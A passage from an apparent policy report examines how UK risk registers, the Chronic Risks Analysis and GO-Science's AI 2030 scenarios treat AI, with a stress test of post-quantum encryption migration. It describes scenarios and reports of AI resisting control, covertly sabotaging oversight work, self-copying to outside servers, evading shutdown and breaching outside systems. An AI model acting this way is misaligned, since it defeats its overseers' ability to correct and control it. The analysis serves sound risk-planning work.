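The top band on the scale for deaths is "over 1,000". Suppose that two events each have a 10 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, and that one would kill 1,500 people and the other 1.5 million. Both score 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, so they appear in the same square of the grid, even though the expected number of deaths is 150 for the first and 150,000 for the second. Yet an accident that kills 190 people scores lower on this measure than one that kills 210.

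If the bands kept rising by a factor of five, 1,500 deaths would still be a 5, but 1.5 million would be a 9. Covid-19, which killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, would be an 8. The economic scale has a similar ceiling. One per cent of British GDP is about £30 billion, so a shock that cost 1 per cent of GDP would be in the same top band as one that cost 30 per cent.

The ceiling on impact scores does little harm for most of the register. A train crash or a chemical fire will not kill a million people, and a local planner who sees a 5 knows to take the risk seriously. The ceiling matters when someone has to decide how much to spend on one catastrophe rather than another, because the grid gives them all the same score. It matters especially for AI, since the scenarios that worry people most are far above the ceiling. Even if officials added loss of control over AI to the register and scored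 it 5, a minister could not tell from the score whether they meant a month of disruption or the worst event in British history.

The likelihood scale has a similar problem at its other end, where a chance of 1 in 600 and a chance of 1 in 60,000 both score 1.

### The review that moved chronic risks out

Two outside inquiries shaped the present method. A House of Lords committee on risk assessment and risk planning reported in 2021 on how Britain prepares for extreme risks, and the Royal Academy of Engineering then examined the NSRA. Together they urged officials to look more than two years ahead, keep less of the assessment secret, and stop relying on a single worst case for each risk. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review led by University* records that a Sheffield researcher led the Academy's work and that the findings fed into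 the 2023 changes.

The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) describes the resulting overhaul as the most substantial since the NSRA began. Officials now assess accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two. After Covid-19, they added a measure of whether government could keep delivering services, and updated the measures for disruption to schools and children's services. They also brought the public register into line with the classified assessment for the first time, withholding only a small number of entries for reasons of national security or commercial confidentiality.

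The five-year period is more useful for AI now than it was in 2023, when it reached only to 2028. From 2026 it reaches to 2031, which is inside the range of 2030 to 2040 that some analysts consider plausible for AGI. But the two-year limit, which Professional Security's *UK risk register digest* pointed out, still applies to attacks. The same article questioned the use of past frequencies to estimate probability, given that in some places a flood that used to come once in a hundred years now comes once in three. This objection is stronger for AI, which has no long record to extrapolate from.

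The overhaul kept the open-ended top band and the single scenario for most risks, although officials add scenarios where the consequences would differ greatly, as with coastal, river and surface-water flooding. The Cabinet Office is reviewing the method again and considering whether to assess several scenarios for each risk. Any changes would start in 2027.

The most important change for AI was the removal of chronic risks. Officials had already taken them out of the NSRA, and in 2023 they took them out of the public register to match. Civil Service World's *Climate change dropped from government risk register* reported the official reasoning that chronic risks call for changes in strategy and policy rather than an emergency response. A list of discrete events is easier for emergency services to use. The government promised a new process for chronic risks.

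### AI's first appearance

AI first appeared in the register in that same edition, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023). Officials had just stopped including chronic risks in the assessment, and AI was classed as chronic from the start, so it has never had a likelihood or impact score in the public register.

The passage on AI was short. CSO's *UK calls artificial intelligence a “chronic risk” to its national security* quotes officials as writing that there was "uncertainty about its transformative impact", and notes that they did not assess in detail how AI could threaten the country. They mentioned disinformation and damage to the economy, then cited work under way elsewhere, including the upcoming summit at Bletchley Park and a central function to monitor AI risks.

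Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned" and that ministers did not know what to do about it. He wanted a sub-committee of the National Security Council to track AI. Three years later Jones, by then Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the 2026 edition to Parliament, which still classed AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet committee on AI that Burnham announced that November was fairly close to what Jones had proposed.

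The January 2025 edition added little. The UK government acknowledged that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were an increase in misinformation and, if the country handled AI badly, a loss of economic competitiveness. Neither is an event that would require an emergency response. Officials listed "impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" among 26 chronic risks, but the analysis behind the list was classified.

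### The Chronic Risks Analysis

A public version, the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, followed in July 2025. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced it jointly and chose not to use probabilities, reasoning that ordinary probabilistic assessment works less well for systemic problems that never end. The chapters instead describe the evidence, list weak points and existing remedies, outline how the risks might develop, and map the links between them.

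The entry on AI runs to four pages and concentrates on frontier models. It opens by warning that rapid advances could outpace safety measures and disrupt society. Most of its evidence is about harms already present in 2025: biased decisions, poisoned training data, breaches of privacy, fraud, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse. It suggests that frontier AI could lead firms to combine people with AI rather than replace them outright, but also warns that automating cognitive tasks could reduce employment and therefore tax revenue.

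The brief forward-looking part says that, in the short term, disinformation could erode trust in government and the media, and easily available models could help less skilled attackers. Over the longer term, it says, the number of jobs AI will displace is uncertain, and an arms race could make global agreement on misuse harder to reach. A diagram links AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, because someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon. It also links AI to cyber attacks, organised crime and the power of large technology companies.

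The chapter does not mention loss of control, AGI or AI systems that build their successors, although it cites the Government Office for Science's 2023 study of frontier AI, which discusses when AGI might arrive. Unlike the register, the chapter does not assign probabilities, so it could have included a scenario that nobody knows how to score. Making room for such scenarios was a large part of the reason for having a separate process.

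The advice on using the document may help explain the gap. It tells organisations to pick several chronic risks, imagine how they might combine, and trace the consequences from one year to twenty years ahead. In the worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware while a shortage of skilled staff leaves firms undefended. The guidance cautions against "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives" and presents the future as a mixture of good and bad, like the present. This is sensible for a workshop on skills shortages, but experts disagree about whether the outcome of AI will be extreme, and a facilitator who steers the group back to the middle rules out extreme outcomes before anyone has discussed them. The same guidance does tell people to keep the most challenging scenario and, when first gathering ideas, to reject nothing as too improbable, so a determined group could still consider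 extreme outcomes.

Another weakness of the chronic risks analysis is its age. The UK government described it as a snapshot and planned to publish a new one before the end of this Parliament, which may not end until 2029. The AI chapter's figure for the growth of computing power, a doubling every three to four months, comes from a report published in 2023. Officials can update entries in the register whenever the evidence changes, but the public has no similar arrangement for updates on chronic risks, even though AI changes faster than almost anything else on either list.

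A risk can be classed as chronic and still receive more scrutiny than AI has. Biodiversity loss is on the same list, and the Cabinet Office reports that the government has published a separate assessment of how ecosystem collapse would affect national security. The assessment used structured expert judgment to deal with the uncertainty, and a three-year research programme on early-warning signs has followed. In its paragraph on AI in the same progress report, the Cabinet Office covers jobs, social trust, cyber attacks and deepfakes, and promises to "continue to explore the challenges".

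### What ministers told Parliament

In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a written question asking whether the next edition of the register would include loss of control. Dan Jarvis, a minister of state in the department, replied but did not say whether it would (Jarvis, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said the government keeps all the risks in the register under review so that they are the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. He also noted that AI appears in the 2025 register as a chronic risk and in the Chronic Risks Analysis.

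The opening assurance is a stock sentence, so it is not evidence that anyone was reconsidering how to class AI. The department had used it in *National Security* (Cabinet Office, 2024), when an MP asked for the publication date of the 2025 edition, and again in *Solar Events* (Anderson, 2025), a reply about solar storms.

Jarvis also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios. Officials had therefore thought the danger plausible enough to record, but Jarvis did not suggest that it was also in the NSRA. The government has not published the department's register, so outsiders cannot tell what the scenarios are, how officials rate them, or whether anyone has a plan for them.

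In a second question on the same day, the science department was asked how it defined loss of control and whether other departments shared the definition. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied in March that many experts take the possibility seriously and described the AI Security Institute's research, including a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but did not define the term. This makes planning harder, because two departments that define the term differently could each believe that the other is handling the problem. Four months later Burnham abolished the department that kept the AI risk register.

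### The edition of July 2026

Officials added seven risks to the 2026 edition and removed one, the disruption of Russian gas supplies. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* links the new entries on cyber attacks to a rapid increase in the sophistication and spread of AI. Other additions include election interference and "digital resilience failure", a widespread IT collapse like the one a faulty CrowdStrike update caused in July 2024.

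AI stayed in the chronic category, but the UK government has linked the two lists more closely. At every update, the owner of each acute risk must now provide evidence of how chronic risks, including AI, contribute to it and make it worse. In the water company case, the owner would have to consider whether AI has made attackers more capable. Capability is one of the three judgments behind the likelihood of any attack, so convincing evidence that it has increased could raise the score from 4 to 5, even though AI has no entry of its own.

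Classing AI as a chronic risk is an improvement for some dangers, such as those from what Mitre called empowered non-experts, because the register already lists the kinds of harm they might do. The classification does not suit AI systems that act outside human control, because the register has no entry that they would make worse.

### Whether an AI emergency belongs in the register

There are good reasons to keep speculative scenarios out of the register. The Cabinet Office describes it as a planning tool for professionals, not a prediction. Its readers include the 38 partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for disasters across England. They need to know how many hospital beds or water tankers to arrange. They would have nothing to arrange for a scenario in which AI overturns the world economy, and including one might make them take the other entries less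 seriously.

The method also requires figures for likelihood and impact, and nobody has reliable ones for loss of control. The House of Lords Library described both as uncertain. A likelihood estimate of 2 per cent would put the event in the third column of the grid, while 40 per cent would put it in the fifth. Officials could publish an average, but readers would then compare it with the score for flooding, which is based on decades of measurements.

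Planning for the consequences that different risks share may provide much of the preparation needed for an AI emergency. If an AI system shut down part of the electricity network, hospitals would need the same generators as after a storm. On this view, the cause hardly matters in the first few days, and the register already includes the consequences.

The argument about common consequences is weaker than it looks, because causes matter whenever the response has to deal with the source of the trouble as well as the damage. Before Covid-19, British planners based their pandemic scenario on influenza and assumed that the plan would largely work for other airborne diseases. The government now plans for all five routes by which a disease can spread. After a storm, engineers can repair power lines without opposition. A misaligned AI system might still be running, might have copied itself elsewhere,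 and might have access to the software that the engineers depend on. Stockpiled generators would not help responders to find the system or to decide who had the authority to switch off which computers.

Berry (2026), written with three other MPs, makes a parallel case about foreign technology. The MPs objected that the register omits the risk of a foreign government using its legal powers to cut off or interfere with digital services that Britain relies on. Officials treat dependence on global technology companies as a chronic risk. The MPs replied that a cut-off would be a "specific and acute risk" and needs a different remedy from an ordinary cyber attack, because a backup system from the same country would not help. They also asked the government to release the analysis behind several chronic risks, including AI.

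The distinction between a slow trend and a sudden event applies to AI, and the government already uses it for the climate. It classes climate change as a chronic risk, but the register has entries and scores for floods and heatwaves, which climate change makes more likely. By the same reasoning, the steady growth of AI's capabilities would stay on the chronic list, and a serious incident involving an AI system would go in the register. Such an incident would fit the definition of an acute risk because it would be a discrete event that needed an emergency response.

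The register also includes events with little or no track record. One is a nuclear exchange that begins by miscalculation and does not involve Britain or its allies. No such exchange has happened, yet officials gave it 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact in 2025, and lowered the likelihood to 3 in 2026. Anderson told the House of Lords that officials first listed severe space weather in 2012 because of lessons from the Icelandic volcanic eruptions of 2010. The eruptions had led them to look for other neglected natural hazards. Solar storms, however, have a physical record that scientists can study. The register also includes risks whose scores are very uncertain. For the new entry on digital resilience failure, Infosecurity Magazine reports a likelihood from 1 per cent to over 25 per cent and an impact from moderate to catastrophic.

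By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four versions of Anthropic's Claude had breached outside systems. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that the government has since promised to make Britain better prepared for serious incidents involving autonomous AI. None of the incidents came near the register's threshold of substantial national harm, but they give officials actual cases to reason from, which officials lacked when they first classed AI as a chronic risk in 2023.

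A fairly modest entry could take as its worst case an AI agent that escapes from a test, spreads through commercial data centres and disrupts payments or hospital systems for a fortnight. Officials would first have to decide whether to treat the escape as an accident or the system as an adversary. For an accident, they would look five years ahead and work from data, of which there is little. Treating the system as an adversary would limit them to two years, but they could use the questions about intent, capability and vulnerability, which fit an AI that resists being shut down fairly well. It would probably work best to use those questions over the five-year period, but no current risk category allows this.

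The objections to speculative entries are much stronger for larger possibilities, such as an economy that no longer needs most workers or a permanent loss of human control. A score from 1 to 5 cannot represent these outcomes, and a local emergency planner could do little about them. They need scenario planning instead. If the Cabinet Office adopts multiple scenarios for the NSRA in 2027, it can build on the five AI scenarios that the Government Office for Science wrote in 2023.

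## The Government Office for Science scenarios for AI in 2030

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which works for the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, has produced the fullest public account of how transformative AI might affect Britain. It has written two sets of five scenarios for AI in 2030, one in 2023 and the other in 2026. In the most extreme 2026 scenario, AI outperforms human experts from 2029 and secretly works against human control. GO-Science gives no probabilities and leaves out anything the British government might do in response. Departments have to work out the response themselves, by checking whether their plans would work in each scenario.

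### From 32 combinations to five futures

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how officials made the first set of scenarios, with help from more than 70 experts in universities, industry and government. They grouped 27 sources of uncertainty, such as limits on computing power and the amount of misuse, into five critical uncertainties: what AI can do, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one they described two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030. At the low end of the capability scale, AI would answer requests under human oversight and could not improve itself. At the high end, an early form of AGI would improve itself, set its own goals and act in the physical world without human input.

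Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. Officials checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that made no sense, such as people relying on AI that was weak, dangerous and hard to obtain. Thirteen combinations remained, and a vote among experts helped to pick the final five. The experts were looking for diverse and interesting futures rather than the five most likely. GO-Science called the either-or choices an "unrealistically binary simplification" and put the detail back when it wrote the narratives.

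Officials worked quickly to have the scenarios ready for the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and GO-Science warned that they might have missed some evidence. The report is dated January 2024, but the government did not publish it until April 2025.

The second set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out on 15 June. GO-Science worked on it with AISI and the science department, and outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The new set kept the earlier method but made job losses a sixth uncertainty, because firms can use AI heavily without dismissing many people. It did not report a new vote, and four of its five scenarios are revised versions of old ones. Each of the five has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

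| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover the plausible range for 2030, not the worst and best outcomes imaginable. A capability score of 1 means AI is substantially better than it was in mid-2026, and a security score of 5 means some malicious use still occurs. A high score is desirable for security and cooperation but undesirable for labour displacement.

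### The five futures of 2026

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and specialised data, and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code and does the work of a competent assistant, but skilled people remain better at strategy, negotiation and original thinking. A fall in the AI market in 2028 holds back growth for a while. Cyber defenders generally keep pace with attackers. Trust suffers more than cyber security, because hostile states use AI agents to talk persuasively with voters before elections.

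In Open Frontier, conflict disrupts the supply of chips and AI is no more capable, but far more people have it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, nearly match the best closed ones. Britain depends less on the United States, but attackers can use the same models and remove their safeguards. AI runs cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally operators lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. GO-Science evidently considers loss of control plausible even if progress slows, so a department cannot safely put off considering it until AI is much more capable.

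Augmented Growth is the most hopeful of the five scenarios. By 2030 AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced worker a month. People keep real oversight of what the systems do, and many new jobs appear. Dangerous incidents have pushed developers into making AI safer, and allied countries have agreed on common standards, although it is hard to confirm who complies. Economic growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

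In the Transformation Economy scenario, the technology is similar, but firms use it to replace staff. Unemployment rises to recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. Two American companies supply AI to most of the world. Their profits leave Britain, income tax receipts fall, and welfare costs rise. The security problem is reliance on the United States, since other countries' continued access to the best systems may depend on their wider relations with it.

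Take-Off begins with recursive self-improvement, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Decades of scientific progress take only years. The US government forms a public-private partnership with the leading American companies, and China, close behind, nationalises its AI sector. The US government gets each new system first. Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that.

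In this scenario, the leading system acquires the goal of resisting human control during training, and its developers do not notice. Because they are in a race, the people in charge dismiss safety concerns and let the system run critical systems. It covertly sabotages any work that might limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but every incident looks isolated, every fix seems to work, and nobody can verify its reasoning. People still approve major decisions, but they almost always accept recommendations they barely understand. A government that planned to wait for a clear warning before acting would be poorly prepared, because none comes.

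In Take-Off, competition between states becomes as tense as the Cold War. Even a small lead in AI might let one country blind another's defences with a cyber attack, so governments take greater risks to avoid falling behind, and automated decisions make miscalculation more likely. The British economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but unemployment rises above recession levels and the country loses much of its influence abroad. Looking towards 2040, GO-Science says that in the most extreme case the AI could threaten human existence. All five of Mitre's security problems occur in this scenario, including loss of control and the dangerous race, which the National Security Strategy left out.

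### What changed between 2023 and 2026

GO-Science matched each new scenario with its nearest predecessor, except Augmented Growth, which has none. Each pair of figures below gives the 2023 score first, then the 2026 score. The first set of scenarios had no separate score for job losses.

| 2026 scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
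| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 3 → 1 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 → 5 | 1 → 2 | 4 → 1 | 5 → 4 | 2 → 1 |

(In its own comparison GO-Science gives the new access score for Slow Burn as 2, but the scenario itself has 3.)

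The scores understate the change because the capability scale also shifted. In 2023, the bottom of the scale was AI that answered requests under supervision. By 2026, GO-Science wrote that AI already worked with high autonomy, which ruled out the least capable 2030 scenario in the first set. AI Disappoints became Slow Burn partly because officials no longer thought AI could conclusively disappoint.

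The biggest change in the scores is the drop in security from 4 to 1 in Take-Off. The 2023 set had two scenarios with highly advanced AI. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, powerful open-source models caused serious harm through misuse and accidents. In Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, the systems were fairly safe, but one might have become too general for anyone to evaluate fully. GO-Science reasonably merged the two because they overlapped. As a result, the only scenario in which AI outperforms experts is now also the one in which it is misaligned. If a plan fails in Take-Off, officials cannot tell whether extreme capability or misalignment caused the failure. They also have no scenario in which a superhuman system faithfully obeys a foreign government, which a security planner would surely want to consider.

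The middle trajectory may be more cautious than it sounds, because it implies a considerable slowdown in AI's progress on software tasks. GO-Science cites figures from METR, a research group that measures the length of the software tasks AI can complete alone about half the time. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Elsewhere GO-Science gives a slower rate of one doubling every seven months. AI would reach software tasks that take a month of human work (about 170 hours) in early 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. GO-Science places month-long tasks in 2029 or 2030 in the two futures where progress "continues". It warns against simple extrapolation from METR's measure, however, since programming tasks are tidier than most office work.

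### Slow Burn and the mathematics of autumn 2026

Part of the new set is already out of date. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which describe capability in almost the same words, AI in 2030 supports scientific advances but remains "limited at producing novel insights". Less than six months after the scenarios were published, CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reported that AI models had solved century-old problems in mathematics.

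Another example came on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased Claude model had found a new quantum method of attacking some problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Lattice problems underlie the encryption that governments are adopting as protection against quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of independent cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that as keys get larger, security against quantum attack grows much more slowly than experts had believed. The method is certainly a novel insight, but it breaks nothing today because, at the key sizes people use, it needs far more computation than older attacks, which are themselves impractical.

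GO-Science could defend Slow Burn by arguing that mathematics is unusual. Computers can check many proofs automatically, so developers can train AI on millions of attempts and reward the correct ones. No such check exists for a hypothesis in biology or a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions. GO-Science noted in its evidence that gains might not transfer easily beyond mathematics and coding. A narrower version of Slow Burn therefore remains plausible, in which AI makes discoveries in mathematics but is still weak at open-ended work. Few jobs involve proving theorems, so most of the scenario's effects on jobs and growth would still follow.

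However, the claim as written is out of date. GO-Science lists mathematics among the fields where AI beats experts only in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, not in Slow Burn, so in mathematics 2026 already looks more like those two futures than like the slow ones. This is the second time that AI has passed the bottom of GO-Science's range well before 2030. Anyone using Slow Burn as the cautious case should first raise its level of capability.

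Other events fit the scenarios better. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were a mild version of the rogue systems in Open Frontier, but the models were closed and run by their own developers. AISI's November letter on recursive self-improvement is relevant to Take-Off, which depends on AI automating AI research by about 2029.

### A stress test: replacing Britain's encryption

GO-Science recommends stress-testing real plans, and the national timetable for new encryption is a good candidate because it has fixed dates before and after 2030.

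Secure connections on the internet usually begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if they have never been in contact before. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time but that a large quantum computer could. The remedy is post-quantum cryptography, based on problems that should be hard for both kinds of machine. NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* announced the British timetable in March 2025. It has three stages:

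- By 2028, organisations find out where they use vulnerable encryption and draw up a plan.
- By 2031, they move their highest-priority services.
- By 2035, they move everything else.

NCSC's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography* gives good reasons for taking a decade to migrate. The work can outlast several changes of leadership in a large organisation, and the final standards for important internet protocols were not due until about 2027. Some industrial sensors cannot be upgraded or are very hard for engineers to reach.

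Delaying the move to new encryption matters even before anyone can break the old encryption, because spies can record messages now and decrypt them later. If a department sends a file in 2027 that must stay secret until 2040, and an adversary who recorded it can break the encryption in 2032, moving to new encryption in 2031 would protect later files but not that one.

The timetable is a response to quantum computers. AI could disrupt it by helping engineers build a quantum computer sooner, by finding a mathematical shortcut that breaks today's encryption on ordinary machines, or by finding a weakness in the encryption meant to replace it.

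In Take-Off, expert-beating AI arrives in 2029, about two years before the priority deadline and six before the final one. If a code-breaking quantum computer were still 15 years away in 2029 at the pace of human research, and AI made that research five times faster, the computer would arrive in 2032. Priority services would be safe by then, but other systems could remain exposed for up to three years. Building the hardware might well take longer, since experiments and manufacturing are harder to speed up than thinking. But a mathematical shortcut would not require a factory and could arrive in 2029, before either deadline.

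The other scenarios make the timetable harder to meet at different points. AI far outperforms experts at mathematics in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy too, so a shortcut is also possible in those scenarios. In Transformation Economy, tax revenue falls just as the public sector has to pay for the last and most difficult upgrades. In Slow Burn, the threat grows more slowly, but the 2028 market fall cuts business investment at the start of the priority stage. In Open Frontier, a chip shortage could delay new equipment, and criminals could run any attack that an open model found.

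AI would also help defenders. Even in the slower scenarios it writes nearly all code, so it could find and replace vulnerable encryption in old software much faster than the NCSC allowed for. It could not do the same for a sensor sealed inside a machine. In the Take-Off scenario, the government might be entrusting its encryption to a system that was secretly resisting control.

In every scenario, it helps if organisations move their longest-lived secrets first, whatever the official date, and build in "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without rebuilding the system. The NCSC already advises building in this agility. CIRG also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that one discovery does not defeat both. The difficulty is that some equipment has its protections built in for its entire working life, as Sabin (2026) pointed out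 in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*.

A partial version of this test took place in the first week of December 2026. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the British agency advised organisations to keep to the existing dates after Anthropic published its lattice results. Then, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency, and two other US agencies issued a joint statement. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told the agencies of discoveries that affected some encryption already in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move at once.

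The NCSC confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. He said that Britain had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The NCSC did not change its dates, which Whitehouse said "aren't optional".

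There is a case for keeping the current dates. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and a rushed migration can create new security holes. The timetable also resembles the American one. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* gives US federal deadlines of the end of 2030 or the end of 2031 for the most important systems, depending on the type of encryption, and 2035 for the rest. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in its statement on the American warning that meeting the deadlines would "significantly increase the likelihood" of protection.

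Others are moving faster, including Google, which in March 2026 brought its recommended date forward to 2029. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reported that experts thought a capable quantum computer could arrive before 2031. Sources also disagree somewhat about who might exploit such discoveries. Whitehouse expected this one to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals, while the US agencies, in The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, expected AI's new abilities in general to reach criminals and hostile states.

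Only people who have seen the secret discovery can judge whether 2031 is soon enough. The 2035 date looks weaker on public evidence alone, because it is safe only if AI makes no major advance in code-breaking for nine years, and AI companies reported advances to the US government in 2026.

### Futures without probabilities

GO-Science declined to estimate how likely each scenario is. It argued that calculation cannot remove deep uncertainty, and that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios or move from one to another. The second argument is strong, because probabilities work best for mutually exclusive outcomes, and a detailed story with a market fall in 2028 and two dominant companies in 2030 will almost certainly not come true in every detail. Publishing probabilities could also do harm. If GO-Science gave Take-Off 5 per cent and Augmented Growth 40 per cent, many departments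 would plan only for Augmented Growth.

Without probabilities, officials have to decide privately how seriously to take each scenario. One team may treat all five as equally likely while another drops the one it finds least comfortable, and neither has to defend its choice. GO-Science also has no simple way to tell departments that a scenario has become more or less plausible. The mathematical results, for example, should have made Slow Burn less plausible.

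GO-Science is also less agnostic than its rule suggests. It says that the frontier market will probably stay concentrated and that AI will "likely" work more autonomously by 2030. It expects human-level ability in dangerous fields such as hacking to arrive before reliable ways to keep AI aligned. The set also includes three capability trajectories, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Unlike the scenarios, these are mutually exclusive, and if GO-Science can make the judgments above, it could give rough probability ranges for them.

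A department can often make a decision without a full estimate. Suppose that moving an archive to new encryption three years early costs an extra £10 million, and would prevent £500 million of damage in Take-Off and none in the other futures. The early move is worthwhile if the chance of Take-Off is above 2 per cent (10 ÷ 500), so officials need not agree on an exact figure. GO-Science's guidance does not include such a calculation, and adding it would not require one agreed official forecast.

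### Futures without a British response

The scenarios are "policy off", meaning they include no new action by the UK government, to give departments a neutral background. If a scenario already included a strict licensing law, nobody could use it to find out what difference such a law would make. Leaving out new policy also stops GO-Science, a scientific office, from appearing to recommend policies.

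Every scenario is unrealistic because it assumes that the government takes no new action. In its first report, GO-Science called it "implausible" to imagine that the government would do nothing before 2030. In the Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment reaches recession levels and there are mass protests, yet ministers apparently change no laws. Real governments would respond, perhaps badly, and some of the dangers of a crisis come from hurried responses. A plan that works in these scenarios may fail if the government introduces taxes, emergency powers or a ban on certain models.

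The rule also applies only to Britain. In the scenarios, the US government forms a partnership with its AI companies, the Chinese government nationalises its own, and various governments restrict trade. This makes Britain look more helpless than it would be, although GO-Science is right that no single government should overstate its influence. Augmented Growth, the most hopeful future, seems to break the rule. Its cooperation score is 5 because allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on safety standards, and Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so this future depends on a British policy. The futures with heavy use of AI are also based on the assumption that Britain keeps its access to foreign models.

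GO-Science could keep the neutral versions and add a second round to the exercise, in which one team plays the government and another works out how companies, voters and other states react. It already does part of this in its guidance, where it suggests "backcasting" (choosing a desired future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there) and asks officials to test their plans against sudden shocks.

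### Use by departments

GO-Science says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that demand is regular, but it does not list the policies. It hopes the new set will become a shared baseline. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) passed on GO-Science's instructions to a wider audience of officials. In them, GO-Science asks each team to decide what it would need to monitor to know which future was approaching.

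GO-Science describes only one case in detail, from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials there assumed high AI capability and asked how the health and care system would deploy AI, govern it and capture its value. They chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each scenario further into the future. They then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector whether the results were credible, and revised them based on the interviews. By leaving out both slow futures, the department made the kind of judgment about likelihood that GO-Science had avoided, and after the autumn of 2026 that judgment looks like a good one. The case study describes the method but does not identify any health policy that changed as a result.

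There is less evidence from the security departments. The Home Office, Cabinet Office, Foreign Office and Ministry of Defence all contributed to the workshops for the 2026 scenarios, but GO-Science does not say whether any department has since tested a plan against them. The Ministry of Defence also does its own long-range futures work.

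## Defence planning and the pace of AI

The Ministry of Defence plans on three timescales. Its futures programme, Global Strategic Trends, looks out to 2055. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 considered the world up to 2040 and planned the armed forces up to 2035. The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026, which pays for the review, covers only four years. Its funding ends just as the period in which some analysts think AGI plausible, 2030 to 2040, begins.

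### Global Strategic Trends

The Ministry of Defence's Global Strategic Trends programme began under the last Labour government, about 21 years before its latest edition, and provides background for the defence reviews held every four or five years, according to Pacific Forum's *Navigating a more dangerous and uncertain future*. The Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a military think tank inside the ministry, leads the research, and several other countries now take part. In the previous edition, *Global Strategic Trends* (2018), the ministry said it looked 30 years ahead because planners might otherwise assume a future that fitted their preconceptions.

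The seventh edition of the Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) has six drivers of change, 22 trends and five scenarios. Minnich (2025) described the scenarios as fictitious "worlds" and a new framework, although the 2018 edition also had some short alternative futures. The Ministry describes the 2024 scenarios as pathways into a future world order, and they are not mainly about AI, unlike the GO-Science scenarios.

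One trend on the list is that societies and economies will become "increasingly automated and artificial intelligence-dependent". Others include more migration, pollution and political polarisation. A list of separate trends suits changes that build up over decades. It suits a sudden jump in AI much less well, because AI that did decades of research in a few years would also alter most of the other trends, starting with the environment and the economy.

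The Ministry of Defence also attaches a notice that the findings are not official policy. This means the researchers can write about unwelcome futures, but nobody else has to take the findings into account.

### AI in the Strategic Defence Review

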